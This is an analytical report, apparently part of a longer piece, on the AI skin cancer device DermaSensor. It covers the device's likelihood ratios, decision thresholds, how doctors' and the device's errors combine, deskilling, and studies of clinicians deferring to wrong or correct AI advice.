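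Researchers usually publish a number needed to biopsy, which is how many lesions clinicians biopsy for each cancer they find. It is 1 divided by the average probability of cancer. DermaSensor's figure is 29 for "Monitor", compared with 17 for scores of 1 to 3, 5.5 for scores of 4 to 7, and 2.5 for scores of 8 to 10.

The number of lesions biopsied for each cancer found varies with the clinician and the kind of lesion. The primary care physicians in DERM-SUCCESS biopsied about 7 lesions for each cancer of any kind, but 54 for each melanoma, partly because they suspected other cancers in many of them. The dermatologists in DERM-ASSESS III (Hartman, Trepanowski and colleagues, 2023, *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study with a handheld elastic scattering spectroscopy*) biopsied only lesions that they suspected of being melanoma, and 44 of the 440 lesions, or one in 10, were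 melanomas. In the Nevisense trial, 13.7% of the lesions were melanomas, or about one in 7.

A number needed to biopsy describes the average lesion a clinician samples, whereas a threshold describes the least suspicious lesion worth sampling. Of ten lesions that yield one melanoma, one might have had a 40% chance of being melanoma and several others 2% or 3%. The dermatologist's threshold must therefore be below 10%, though the published number does not show how far below. So although 29 biopsies for one cancer may look wasteful next to the figures above, a doctor cannot conclude that specialists would leave such a lesion alone.

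### When a negative result can change the decision

A device that doctors may use only on suspicious lesions can change what they do only if they don't have to biopsy every suspicious lesion. The decision can depend on how suspicious the lesion is. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer consider a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once or do a test first, and derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, because even a positive result would not justify treating. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would not justify withholding treatment. The test is worth doing only between the two. For skin lesions, the scan is the test, and referral or biopsy takes the place of treatment.

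If we ignore the small cost of the scan, we can calculate both limits for DermaSensor from the DERM-SUCCESS figures. The upper limit is the odds at the doctor's threshold divided by the negative likelihood ratio. The lower limit is the same odds divided by the positive likelihood ratio, which is about 1.2.

| Doctor's threshold for referral or biopsy | Starting probabilities at which the device's result can change the decision |
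|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.8% to 4% |
| 3% | about 2.5% to 12% |
| 5% | about 4% to 19% |
| 10% | about 8% to 34% |

A doctor who refers lesions with at least a 3% chance of cancer should let a "Monitor" result cancel a referral only if the chance before the scan was no higher than about 12%. The average lesion in DERM-SUCCESS had a higher chance than that. A doctor with a 10% threshold could properly leave most of the same lesions alone after a negative result. The two doctors can agree about the device and the lesion but decide differently because they disagree about how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless procedure.

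At the lower end, "Investigate Further" can change the decision only for lesions just below the threshold, because a positive result raises the odds of cancer so little. A high score can raise them more. In DERM-SUCCESS, scores of 8 to 10 multiplied the odds by about 4, enough to take a lesion's probability of cancer from 1% to nearly 4%.

Any lesion above the upper limit should go to biopsy or referral even if the device result is negative, so there is no reason to scan it for that decision. The rule that dermatologists should not use Nevisense on lesions they have already decided to biopsy has much the same effect, but doesn't require them to estimate a percentage.

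A similar rule is already in use for bowel cancer. NICE recommends a faecal immunochemical test, which measures blood in stool, to guide referral for many patients with bowel symptoms. Doctors can consider referring patients with a rectal mass without the test. They should also not delay referral because of a result below the cut-off if ongoing unexplained symptoms still cause strong clinical concern. These two recommendations cover patients who are above the upper limit before the test and patients whose doctors are still worried after it. DermaSensor's label summary gives family doctors neither instruction for most patients.

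Below the upper limit, a doctor who follows the model will still miss some cancers. In DERM-SUCCESS, acting on every "Monitor" result would have avoided 281 biopsies of benign lesions but left 10 cancers unsampled, or about 28 avoided biopsies for each missed cancer. This is worthwhile only if delaying the diagnosis of one cancer does less harm than 28 needless biopsies. DermaSensor suggests that the device could "rule out" 20.7% of suspicious lesions from further evaluation, but that figure is the share of benign lesions the device cleared and excludes the cancers it also cleared.

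### Melanoma and the likelihood ratio

The ratio of 0.22 is an average over cancers that the device detects at different rates. In DERM-SUCCESS, it missed 2 of 86 squamous cell carcinomas and 2 of 90 basal cell carcinomas, which gives a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.11 for each. It did worse on melanoma. The table below shows the ratio calculated from each study's sensitivity and specificity, using the melanoma results that Innolitics reproduces and DermaSensor's summary of DERM-ASSESS III. It also shows how a negative result changes the probability for a mole that started with a 14% chance of being one of the lesions counted in that row.

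| Study and lesions counted | Missed | Negative likelihood ratio | A 14% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-SUCCESS, melanoma, all ages | 5 of 29 | 0.73 | 11% |
| DERM-SUCCESS, melanoma and severely atypical moles, age 40 and over | 4 of 41 | 0.42 | 6% |
| DERM-ASSESS III, melanoma and severely atypical moles | 8 of 88 | 0.28 | 4% |
| DERM-ASSESS III, melanoma | 2 of 44 | 0.14 | 2% |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was worthless, so 0.73 provides almost no information, while 0.14 is good evidence against melanoma. The true ratio could be anywhere between the two. DERM-SUCCESS included only 29 melanomas, so the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 64% to 94%, and one more miss would have lowered the estimate by more than three percentage points. The analysis restricted to patients aged 40 and over fits the label better, but it reaches 41 cases only by including severely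 atypical moles.

The more favourable results come from dermatology practices that see a lot of melanoma, and DermaSensor cautions that they may not reflect how the device performs in primary care. The DERM-SUCCESS rows are a better guide for a family doctor, although they rest on fewer cases. The man's mole is pigmented and the main worry is melanoma, so his doctor should be slower to accept "Monitor" than the pooled figure of 0.22 suggests. With a 14% chance of melanoma and a threshold of 3%, three of the four rows lead to referral.

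### Lesions unlike those in the study

Physicians had already found every lesion in DERM-SUCCESS suspicious enough to biopsy. Doctors who buy the device may scan milder lesions as well, which would lower the starting probability of cancer and could change the device's specificity. Innolitics records that the company, while developing the algorithm, estimated a specificity of 20.6% for lesions that physicians had biopsied and 33.0% for lesions they had selected but not biopsied. If the device clears more of the milder lesions and still catches as many cancers, a negative result is stronger evidence that a milder lesion is benign. But it is less certain that the unbiopsied lesions were benign.

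Two small studies of lesions that patients had chosen themselves found very different specificities for the device. DermaSensor reports that at one US primary care site, the device had a specificity of 61% and caught 9 of 10 cancers. In *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage*, a study the company did not initiate, Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested 150 such lesions at three dermatology offices. The device caught all 22 cancers, but its specificity was only 9.4%, and it displayed "Monitor" for just 12 lesions.

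None of those 12 lesions was a cancer, which gives a negative predictive value of 100%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if one in five "Monitor" results were wrong, all 12 would still be correct about 7% of the time. The company's account of the study also gives a negative predictive value of 75% against the dermatologists' own management decisions, so they would have acted on 3 of the 12 lesions.

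Some lesions have no accuracy data. The DERM-SUCCESS investigators did not enrol lesions on the palms or soles, under the nails, within 1 cm of the eye, or on or next to scars, and the company has not tested the device on rare skin cancers. A doctor who gets "Monitor" on such a lesion has no likelihood ratio to apply and should decide as if there had been no scan. The company also has not specifically evaluated the device in patients with weakened immune systems or a genetic predisposition to melanoma. These patients have a higher risk to begin with, so a negative result must lower it more before a doctor can safely forgo a biopsy.

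### Using a rough estimate

The model requires a probability from before the scan, and few family doctors could say whether a mole has a 10% or a 20% chance of being cancer. They can still check whether that uncertainty affects the decision. If a doctor thinks the chance is between 15% and 30%, a "Monitor" result lowers it to between about 4% and 8.5%, using the pooled ratio. That whole range is above a 3% threshold, so the doctor should refer without needing a better estimate. If the starting range were 5% to 15%, the decision would depend on where in that range the mole fell, and an appointment with a dermatologist would be a better way to find out than a more careful guess.

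The doctor should make this estimate before seeing the device's result. The likelihood ratio already accounts for that result, so a doctor who lowers the estimate after seeing "Monitor" and then applies the ratio counts the same evidence twice.

Repeating the scan is not a good way to become more certain, and a doctor who keeps scanning a worrying mole until the device shows "Monitor" learns very little about it. Two "Monitor" results would multiply the odds of cancer by 0.22 twice, reducing a 30% chance to about 2%, only if the errors in the two scans were independent. A cancer that reflects light like a benign mole will probably do so both times. Innolitics also reports that agreement on negative results between different physicians using the same device was only 44.8%, about as low as between repeat scans.

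## How many of the AI's misses could a clinician's own judgement catch?

The doctor's own examination is a better check on a "Monitor" result than a repeat scan if doctors tend to recognise the cancers that the device misses. In DERM-SUCCESS, the device missed 10 of 224 cancers. The primary care physicians, who assessed each lesion without seeing the device's result, had a sensitivity of 83.0%, so they missed about 38. If their errors were independent of the device's, the physicians would have recognised 83% of the ten cancers it missed, or about eight.

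### Three ways to combine two opinions

Whether those eight patients reach a dermatologist depends on what the doctor does when the two assessments disagree. The doctor could refer if either is positive, refer only if both are, or simply follow the device. Under the "either" rule, a cancer slips through only when doctor and device both miss it. With independent errors, the sensitivity is

1 − (0.045 × 0.170) = 99.2%

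Under the "both" rule, doctor and device must each recognise the cancer, which gives

0.955 × 0.830 = 79.3%

A doctor who follows the device has the same sensitivity as the device, 95.5%. The table shows each rule's results for the lesions in DERM-SUCCESS, calculated from the accuracy figures that Innolitics reproduces and assuming the doctor's and the device's errors are independent on benign lesions too.

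| Who gets a referral | Cancers missed, of 224 | Sensitivity | Benign lesions referred, of 1,355 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions the physician thinks are cancer | 38 | 83.0% | 621 | 54.2% |
| Lesions the device flags | 10 | 95.5% | 1,074 | 20.7% |
| Lesions either one flags | 2 | 99.2% | 1,203 | 11.2% |
| Lesions both flag | 46 | 79.3% | 492 | 63.7% |

The "both" rule misses more cancers than the physicians do without the device. A doctor who drops a suspicion because of a "Monitor" result, and also ignores an "Investigate Further" result on a mole that looks harmless, is following this rule, perhaps without realising it.

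DermaSensor's label doesn't specify a rule, so a doctor can overrule a correct positive as easily as a wrong negative. The reader studies suggest that doctors do overrule correct positives. In one study, 118 primary care physicians viewed images of lesions suggestive of melanoma and decided whether to refer, then decided again after seeing the device's result. Their sensitivity for melanoma rose from 70.2% to 79.1%. In the DERM-ASSESS III trial, the device detected 42 of 44 melanomas on its own. If it did about as well on the readers' cases, the physicians must have declined to refer many melanomas that it had flagged.

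### What the "either" rule costs

In the DERM-SUCCESS lesions, the "either" rule finds about 8 more cancers than following the device alone and refers about 129 more benign lesions, or roughly 16 needless referrals for each extra cancer. Doctors who refer at a 3% chance of cancer already accept about 32 needless referrals for each cancer, so by that standard the extra referrals are justified.

It also means the device would prevent few referrals. The doctor would refer about 1,425 of the 1,579 lesions, or nine in ten. Referring the remaining 154 as well would catch the last two cancers, with about 76 needless referrals for each. A device with this specificity can't give a clinic both the 99.2% sensitivity and a large drop in referrals.

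### Do doctors and the device miss the same cancers?

The 99.2% figure depends on the device and the physicians missing cancers independently, which can't be confirmed from the study's totals. The device missed 10 cancers and the physicians missed about 38, so the number missed by both could be anything from 0 to 10. Sensitivity under the "either" rule would be 100% if physicians recognised all of the device's misses, 97.8% if they recognised half, and 95.5%, the same as the device alone, if they recognised none.

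There is reason to expect DermaSensor and a doctor to miss somewhat different cancers, because they use different information. DermaSensor links the light patterns of malignant lesions to features such as the size of cell nuclei and the density of melanocytes (pigment-producing cells), which a doctor cannot see with the naked eye. The doctor can ask the patient whether the mole has changed, which the probe cannot detect. Software that classifies ordinary photographs of skin would probably share more of a doctor's errors, because it works from the same visible features.

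Both the device and physicians are worse at detecting melanoma than other skin cancers. The device caught 82.8% of melanomas in DERM-SUCCESS. In a reader study of mostly pigmented lesions, 77 primary care physicians working without the device caught 68.8% of melanomas, compared with a calculated rate of about 87% for other cancers. Merry, Croghan and colleagues (2025) report in *Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Skin Lesions* that four of the device's eight misses in patients aged 40 and over were melanomas, although melanomas and severely atypical moles made up only about a fifth of the cancers in that age group.

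If doctor and device make independent errors within each type of cancer, and the reader-study figures hold in the clinic, doctors would catch between seven and eight of the device's ten misses, only slightly fewer than the simple calculation predicts. But about four in five of the cancers that both missed would be melanomas or severely atypical moles. For melanoma alone, the "either" rule would have a sensitivity of 94.6%, so both would miss about one melanoma in 19. The pooled figure of 99.2% suggests they would miss only one cancer in 130.

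Even this may be too optimistic, because some melanomas are harder for everyone to detect. Nodular melanomas can be round and even in colour, and unpigmented ones lack the dark patches that make doctors suspicious. Either type could score no points for shape or colour on the NICE checklist. Breakdowns of the device's results by age and skin type cannot show whether the five melanomas it missed were of these kinds. Five misses are also too few for even a lesion-by-lesion comparison to show reliably how often doctor and device fail together.

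The safeguard is weaker still for rare skin cancers. Under the label, doctors should not use the device on lesions that suggest one, but a family doctor can follow that instruction only if they suspect a disease they may never have seen.

The device and the physicians may also share a weakness on darker skin, since both have had less exposure to it. Only 11 of the 1,067 patients in the device's training data had skin type V or VI, though the skin type of another 367 was unknown. The tuning data included more, 70 of 438. DermaSensor says skin colour does not affect the results, and reports a sensitivity for all three cancers of 92.2% in skin types IV to VI, compared with 96.5% in types I to III. In the study of pigmented lesions, unaided physicians caught 80.7% of melanomas in patients with skin type II but 45.5% in those with type V, a figure based on only three melanomas.

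The label advises doctors to rely primarily on clinical concern for pigmented lesions on darker skin. A doctor could read this as permission to discount an "Investigate Further" result on a mole that doesn't concern them, even though the device caught slightly more of the melanomas and severely atypical moles in this group than the physicians did. The group is too small to show whether the device or the physicians are better, so the safest reading is to refer the patient if either the device's result or the physician's judgement is positive.

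### How accurate clinicians are without the device

The physicians in DERM-SUCCESS had a sensitivity of 83.0%. They biopsied every lesion in the study, so the cancers they "missed" must be ones they judged benign but sampled anyway. Cancers that never worried them did not enter the study, so the figure measures how well physicians classify lesions they have picked out and does not measure how many cancers they overlook.

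According to Dermatology Times, in a small primary care study of lesions that patients had chosen themselves, the clinicians' usual management had a sensitivity of 40%, so they would have acted on only four of the ten cancers, while the device flagged nine. Ten cancers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the study illustrates a limit of the "either" rule, which is that the doctor scans only lesions that already look suspicious. If these clinicians had scanned only the lesions they would have acted on, the device could have helped with at most four of the ten cancers.

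Physicians are also less accurate when they are unsure. Researchers often summarise accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that an assessor rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lesion. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Innolitics reports that in DERM-SUCCESS the device scored 0.79 and the physicians 0.74, but the physicians scored only 0.56 on lesions where they had little confidence in their diagnosis. An unsure physician's judgement is therefore a weak check on the device.

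A doctor's uncertainty may be more useful than their guess, because they can refer a mole simply for being hard to judge. The device could reduce that uncertainty too. In the main reader study, physicians made 36.8% of their decisions with high confidence without the device's result and 53.4% with it. Their accuracy also improved, so some of the added confidence was justified, but it would still do harm when the device wrongly returned "Monitor".

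Dermatologists do better, though how much better depends on the lesions and the method. The literature review behind the DERM-SUCCESS design put their sensitivity at about 90%. They often use dermoscopy, examining the skin through a lit magnifier that reveals structures below the surface. Jones, Jurascheck and colleagues (2019), in *Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and triage in primary care*, note that dermoscopy improves specialists' accuracy, but that clinicians without training in it may do no better than with the naked eye. Family doctors therefore need training as well as the instrument if their judgement is to become a stronger safeguard.

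### Two device classes, two ideas of the user

Both of FDA's classes of skin device rely on the physician's judgement to catch the device's errors, but DermaSensor's class, unlike the one in the 2026 order, does not require the physician to be trained in skin cancer.

The argument for requiring training is that a trained physician will catch more of the device's misses. If dermatologists have a sensitivity of 90% and their errors are independent of the device's, they would recognise nine of every ten cancers it missed. The reader studies suggest that family doctors, on the same assumption of independence, would recognise about seven in ten missed melanomas. Dermatologists should also be better at choosing which lesions to scan, which happens before the device can help. DermaSensor advertises 15 minutes of training for its users, which is enough to learn to operate a probe but not to gain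 this expertise.

Family doctors, however, have more to gain from a device. Under the "either" rule, adding a device with 90% sensitivity to a dermatologist with 90% sensitivity would raise their combined sensitivity to 99%, a gain of 9 percentage points. Adding DermaSensor to a family doctor with 68.8% sensitivity for melanoma would raise it to 94.6%, a gain of about 26 points. Patients also tend to see a family doctor first. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, argue that DermaSensor could ease a shortage of dermatologists that leaves patients waiting 35 days on average. But they add that only 5% of the physicians in DERM-SUCCESS were rural, while rural patients wait longest. They also leave open whether the device improves family doctors' performance enough to justify delaying a dermatologist's evaluation.

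The device helps family doctors when its positive result flags a cancer they would have left alone. The worry about their training applies to negative results, because they then have to recognise a cancer that the device has missed. It is therefore reasonable to give family doctors the device to add referrals and still doubt whether they should use it to cancel any. DermaSensor's indications allow both uses.

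### Whether routine use weakens unaided judgement

All of these estimates use the accuracy of physicians who judged lesions without the device's help. If regular use of the device made physicians worse at this, they would catch fewer of its misses. The best-known evidence of such a loss of skill, often called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Computer-aided detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the procedure.

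Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked back at colonoscopies from four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They counted only procedures performed without it, in the three months before and after its introduction. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the rate among 19 experienced endoscopists fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the investigators adjusted for other factors.

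This is an early signal, according to the review. The study had no randomised comparison and covered a short period in one country, so a change in the patients, the season or another trend could explain the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also advises interpreting the fall cautiously.

The review found no other direct evidence, but a prospective trial had appeared a few months earlier. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The investigators recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that correlates with the adenoma detection rate.

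| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing the software than before using it. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after losing the software were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is evidence against a decline as large as the Polish one (adjusted odds ratio 0.69), but a smaller loss remains possible. The results for the inexperienced group are less certain because three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

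The Norwegian trial is not an exact replication. Its endoscopists had agreed to take part and may have been more careful than usual, and the clinics had withdrawn the software before the final measurements. In Poland, the software had just entered routine practice, so endoscopists may have been switching between procedures with and without it. An endoscopist who expects the software to mark polyps might search less carefully when it is unavailable, even with no loss of skill. Such complacency might disappear once the software was permanently removed.

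Neither study shows what happens to doctors who use a skin device. Colonoscopy software helps with the search, whereas a family doctor has to find a suspicious mole before using DermaSensor. The doctor therefore keeps practising that step, but may get less practice at deciding what to do about the mole. If family doctors' sensitivity for melanoma fell by the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, about a fifth, it would drop from 68.8% to 54%. They would then recognise only about half of the melanomas that the device missed, even if they never over-relied on its result.

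## How often do clinicians follow a wrong negative result?

Family doctors can catch about eight of DermaSensor's ten misses in DERM-SUCCESS only if they don't change their minds when the screen shows "Monitor". Nobody seems to have measured how often they change their minds. The manufacturers' reader studies mostly report averages over all cancers, nearly all of which the devices had caught. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong outputs. In two such experiments on skin lesions, German dermatologists gave up about one in seven of their correct judgements, and British family doctors gave up more than half of theirs.

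### What the skin-device reader studies measured

In the reader study attached to DERM-SUCCESS, 108 US primary care physicians used photographs and clinical notes to decide how to manage 50 lesions, half of them cancers, with and without the device's result. DermaSensor, the device's maker, reports that the result raised their sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4% and lowered their specificity from 44.2% to 32.4%. The average physician therefore referred about two more of the 25 cancers and three more of the 25 benign lesions. The company calls the fall in specificity non-significant, but it reports a p-value of 0.026 for referrals, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

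Three other reader studies had similar results. The table shows the change in percentage points when readers saw the device's result. DermaSensor reported the figures for its own device, and the FDA reported those for Nevisense.

| Reader study | Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermaSensor, DERM-SUCCESS lesions | 108 primary care physicians | +9.4 | −11.8 |
| DermaSensor, lesions from an earlier study | 57 primary care physicians | +12.8 | about −5 |
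| DermaSensor, lesions suggestive of melanoma | 118 primary care physicians | +8.1 | −5.6 |
| Nevisense, decision to biopsy | 41 dermatologists | +4.9 | −6.2 |

Both devices flag most of the lesions they measure, so on average their results make doctors more likely to refer or biopsy. This is good for patients whose cancer the device flags, but those whose cancer it misses are too few to affect the average, so we can learn little about them from it.

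A calculation shows how much an average can hide. At its usual sensitivity, DermaSensor would have missed about one of the 25 cancers in the DERM-SUCCESS reader study. Suppose it missed exactly one. Two very different groups of doctors would then produce the same published result:

| | Referred the 24 flagged cancers | Referred the missed cancer | Average over all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who ignore "Monitor" when suspicious | 91.8% | 82% | 91.4% |
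| Doctors who nearly always accept "Monitor" | 95% | 5% | 91.4% |

The first group detects the cancers missed by the device as often as it would without the device, so the safeguard works as described on the label. In the second group, the safeguard fails almost completely. DermaSensor's summary of the study gives no separate figure for missed cancers, so the reported improvement is consistent with either group.

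### What dermatologists did with Nevisense's negatives

FDA's summary for Nevisense goes further and reports how often dermatologists changed their minds. The 41 dermatologists assessed 141 lesions, 60 of them melanomas, from photographs and clinical information. They decided whether to biopsy each one, then saw the device's score and its positive or negative reading, and decided again.

| Change after seeing the Nevisense result | Melanomas | Other lesions |
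|---|---|---|
| Added a biopsy | 144 | 423 |
| Dropped a biopsy | 23 | 218 |

Nevisense helped on balance, since the dermatologists added about six biopsies of melanomas for each one they dropped. But the 23 dropped biopsies are the kind of harm that worried FDA's advisers. Nevisense missed two of the 60 melanomas, and the dermatologists made 82 assessments of those two in total. FDA doesn't report how many of the 23 dropped biopsies involved the two missed melanomas, so the share of those assessments in which a wrong negative led a dermatologist to drop a biopsy could be anywhere from zero to 28%.

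The results for harmless lesions suggest that the rate is nearer to 28%. Nevisense correctly gave a negative reading for 25 of these lesions, which accounted for 1,025 assessments. The dermatologists had initially wanted to biopsy about 74% of harmless lesions, or roughly 750 of those 1,025. If all 218 dropped biopsies followed a negative reading, the dermatologists dropped about 29% of the biopsies they had planned for lesions with negative readings. They would have planned about 75 biopsies for the two missed melanomas, so the same rate predicts about 22 dropped biopsies. They actually dropped 23 across all melanomas.

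This agreement could be a coincidence. Some dermatologists may have dropped a biopsy after a positive reading with a low score, and they may have planned fewer biopsies than average for the lesions that Nevisense read as negative. Still, the counts fit the simple explanation that dermatologists followed roughly three in ten negative readings and could not tell the wrong ones from the right ones. At least one dermatologist chose biopsy for two fewer melanomas with the device than without it, the same number the device missed.

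### Why the MelaFind study and the pivotal trials can't measure deference

MelaFind's main reader study had more participants, but it compared doctors with the device and did not test how they used it. The 155 physicians relied on photographs and case histories to decide whether to biopsy lesions. On average, the dermatologists chose biopsy for 72% of the melanomas, while the device flagged 97%.

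The device in the study missed two melanomas. According to FDA, 71% of the dermatologists would not have biopsied the first, a thin invasive melanoma, and 21% would not have biopsied the second, which had not yet grown below the top layer of skin. Most of them would therefore have left the invasive melanoma unbiopsied even without a negative reading from the device. Two lesions are too few for a general conclusion, but a patient can go without a biopsy after a wrong negative even if the doctor ignores the device's result.

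The pivotal trials, on which FDA mainly based its decisions, can't show how doctors respond to a negative result either. In all three, physicians assessed and biopsied the lesions without seeing the device's output. This is a sound way to measure accuracy, but it means no physician could follow a wrong negative result. We therefore can't infer the sensitivity of a doctor who uses the device from the device's own 95.5% sensitivity.

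### Experiments with planted errors

To measure deference directly, researchers give clinicians outputs that the researchers know are wrong, often attributed to an AI that doesn't exist. The most recent results differ widely. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study from October 2026, participants, mostly nurses, judged AI recommendations for short primary care cases and accepted half of the incorrect ones.

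Specialists were much harder to mislead. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, mostly through the German professional association. Each classified 24 sets of lesion images as benign or malignant and could revise the answer after seeing the AI's advice, which the researchers had made wrong in some cases. In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI then gave wrong advice. The dermatologist changed to the wrong answer in 82 of these, or 14%.

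*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to a family doctor's use of a DermaSensor probe. The researchers showed 50 British family doctors ten skin lesions with patient details. The doctors chose a diagnosis and a management plan, saw the output of a fictitious AI, and could then change both answers. The AI was right about eight lesions, but it called one cancer benign and one harmless lesion malignant.

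For the two lesions that the AI got wrong, the share of doctors' management plans that were correct fell from 54% to 25% after they saw its output. Because 50 doctors assessed both lesions, at least 29 of the 54 correct plans became incorrect. The fall was statistically significant for each lesion, including the cancer. Correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%.

Correct AI outputs helped doctors mainly with benign lesions. For the lesions that Micocci and colleagues considered hard to interpret, correct management rose from 44% to 62.5%, with a significant gain on the benign ones. On everyday cases, the AI did not greatly improve how doctors managed malignant lesions, probably because many doctors already intended to refer those patients. The AI helped largely because doctors accepted its benign results and dropped unnecessary referrals, but the same behaviour led to wrong decisions when the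 AI called a cancer benign.

The study is limited because it tested a wrong negative with only one lesion, three-quarters of the doctors had less than five years' experience, and all of them knew they were in a simulation with no patient at risk. Three of its authors worked for Skin Analytics, which makes AI for detecting skin cancer, but such a company would have little reason to exaggerate how easily doctors follow a wrong result.

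Radiologists have shown the same tendency. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
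|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate how much a wrong suggestion harms a radiologist's own judgement, because the comparison is with mammograms on which the AI had helped. They also measure agreement with a category, not missed cancers, and a radiologist can choose the wrong category and still call the patient back for more tests. Even so, the most experienced group chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Küper and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Tschandl and colleagues found that wrong advice could mislead even experienced clinicians.

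Clinicians also follow errors outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models, cites a study of false positives in which a computer had wrongly read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

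### Do these rates apply to a wrong "Monitor"?

Most of these experiments pool false negatives with other errors, so the rate at which doctors follow a wrong negative result may be higher or lower than the rates reported. Accepting "Monitor" saves a doctor the work of a referral, which could make the result easier to believe. But doctors also fear missing a cancer more than sending a healthy patient to a specialist, which may make them resist it.

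The experiments also contain far more errors than a doctor would see in practice. The AI was wrong on 20% of the lesions in Micocci's survey and 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's, while only 3.4% of DermaSensor's "Monitor" results in DERM-SUCCESS were wrong. Participants who see frequent errors have more chance to become wary. A doctor who has used a device for a year without hearing of a mistake has little reason to doubt it, so doctors could defer to AI more in a clinic than in these studies. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient can ask questions, feel the lesion and worry about the consequences, which an online survey leaves out.

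Applying the experimental rates to DERM-SUCCESS anyway gives a rough idea of the harm. If physicians gave up 14% of their correct judgements, as Küper's dermatologists did, about one of the eight patients whose cancer only the physicians recognised would lose a referral. If they gave up half, four patients would, but even that would barely change an average across the group's 224 patients with cancer.

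### Language models

Wrong advice from a language model can mislead physicians too, but there is less evidence on how often this happens. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tested physicians on rare blood diseases. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. The less experienced physicians lost much of this benefit when the model's answers were biased, and making the model reason for longer did not solve the problem.

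A language model can also influence a doctor earlier in the consultation than a skin probe. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an assistant listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses while physicians were still gathering information. The study reported a sign of overreliance. In Micocci's and Küper's experiments, doctors had already recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's. Physicians who hear a suggestion halfway through taking a history may never form their own opinion. This could also happen with DermaSensor if a busy doctor uses the probe before examining the mole properly.

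### Clinicians also ignore correct advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice from AI, and in several studies they did this more often than they gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice. In Küper's study, dermatologists gave up 82 correct answers because of wrong advice. In 1,384 other cases they were wrong at first and the AI gave them the right answer, but they accepted it in only 139 (10%). They therefore stayed wrong 1,245 times, about 15 times as often as they gave up a correct answer. Their overall accuracy rose by one percentage point.

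An earlier experiment found the same imbalance, although its participants were more willing to change their answers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), dermatologists classified images of possible melanomas with and without an AI classifier. The dermatologist was wrong and the classifier was right in 27% of cases, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in slightly less than half of these. About 15% of all cases therefore stayed wrong despite correct advice. The dermatologist was right and the classifier was wrong in only about 10% of cases, so even following every wrong output would have caused fewer errors than ignoring correct outputs did.

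Physicians can also benefit little from a language model that performs better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

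In DERM-SUCCESS, physicians misjudged 38 skin cancers, and the device flagged about 36 of these if its errors were independent of theirs. A doctor who always followed the device would catch these 36 but miss the eight or so that only the physicians recognised. If doctors instead accepted correct and incorrect results at the rates in Küper's experiment, they would catch about four of the 36 and miss about one of the eight. Most of the potential benefit would be lost because doctors ignored "Investigate Further", while wrong "Monitor" results would do comparatively little harm. A campaign to make doctors generally more sceptical of the device could therefore lead them to miss more cancers than it helped them catch.

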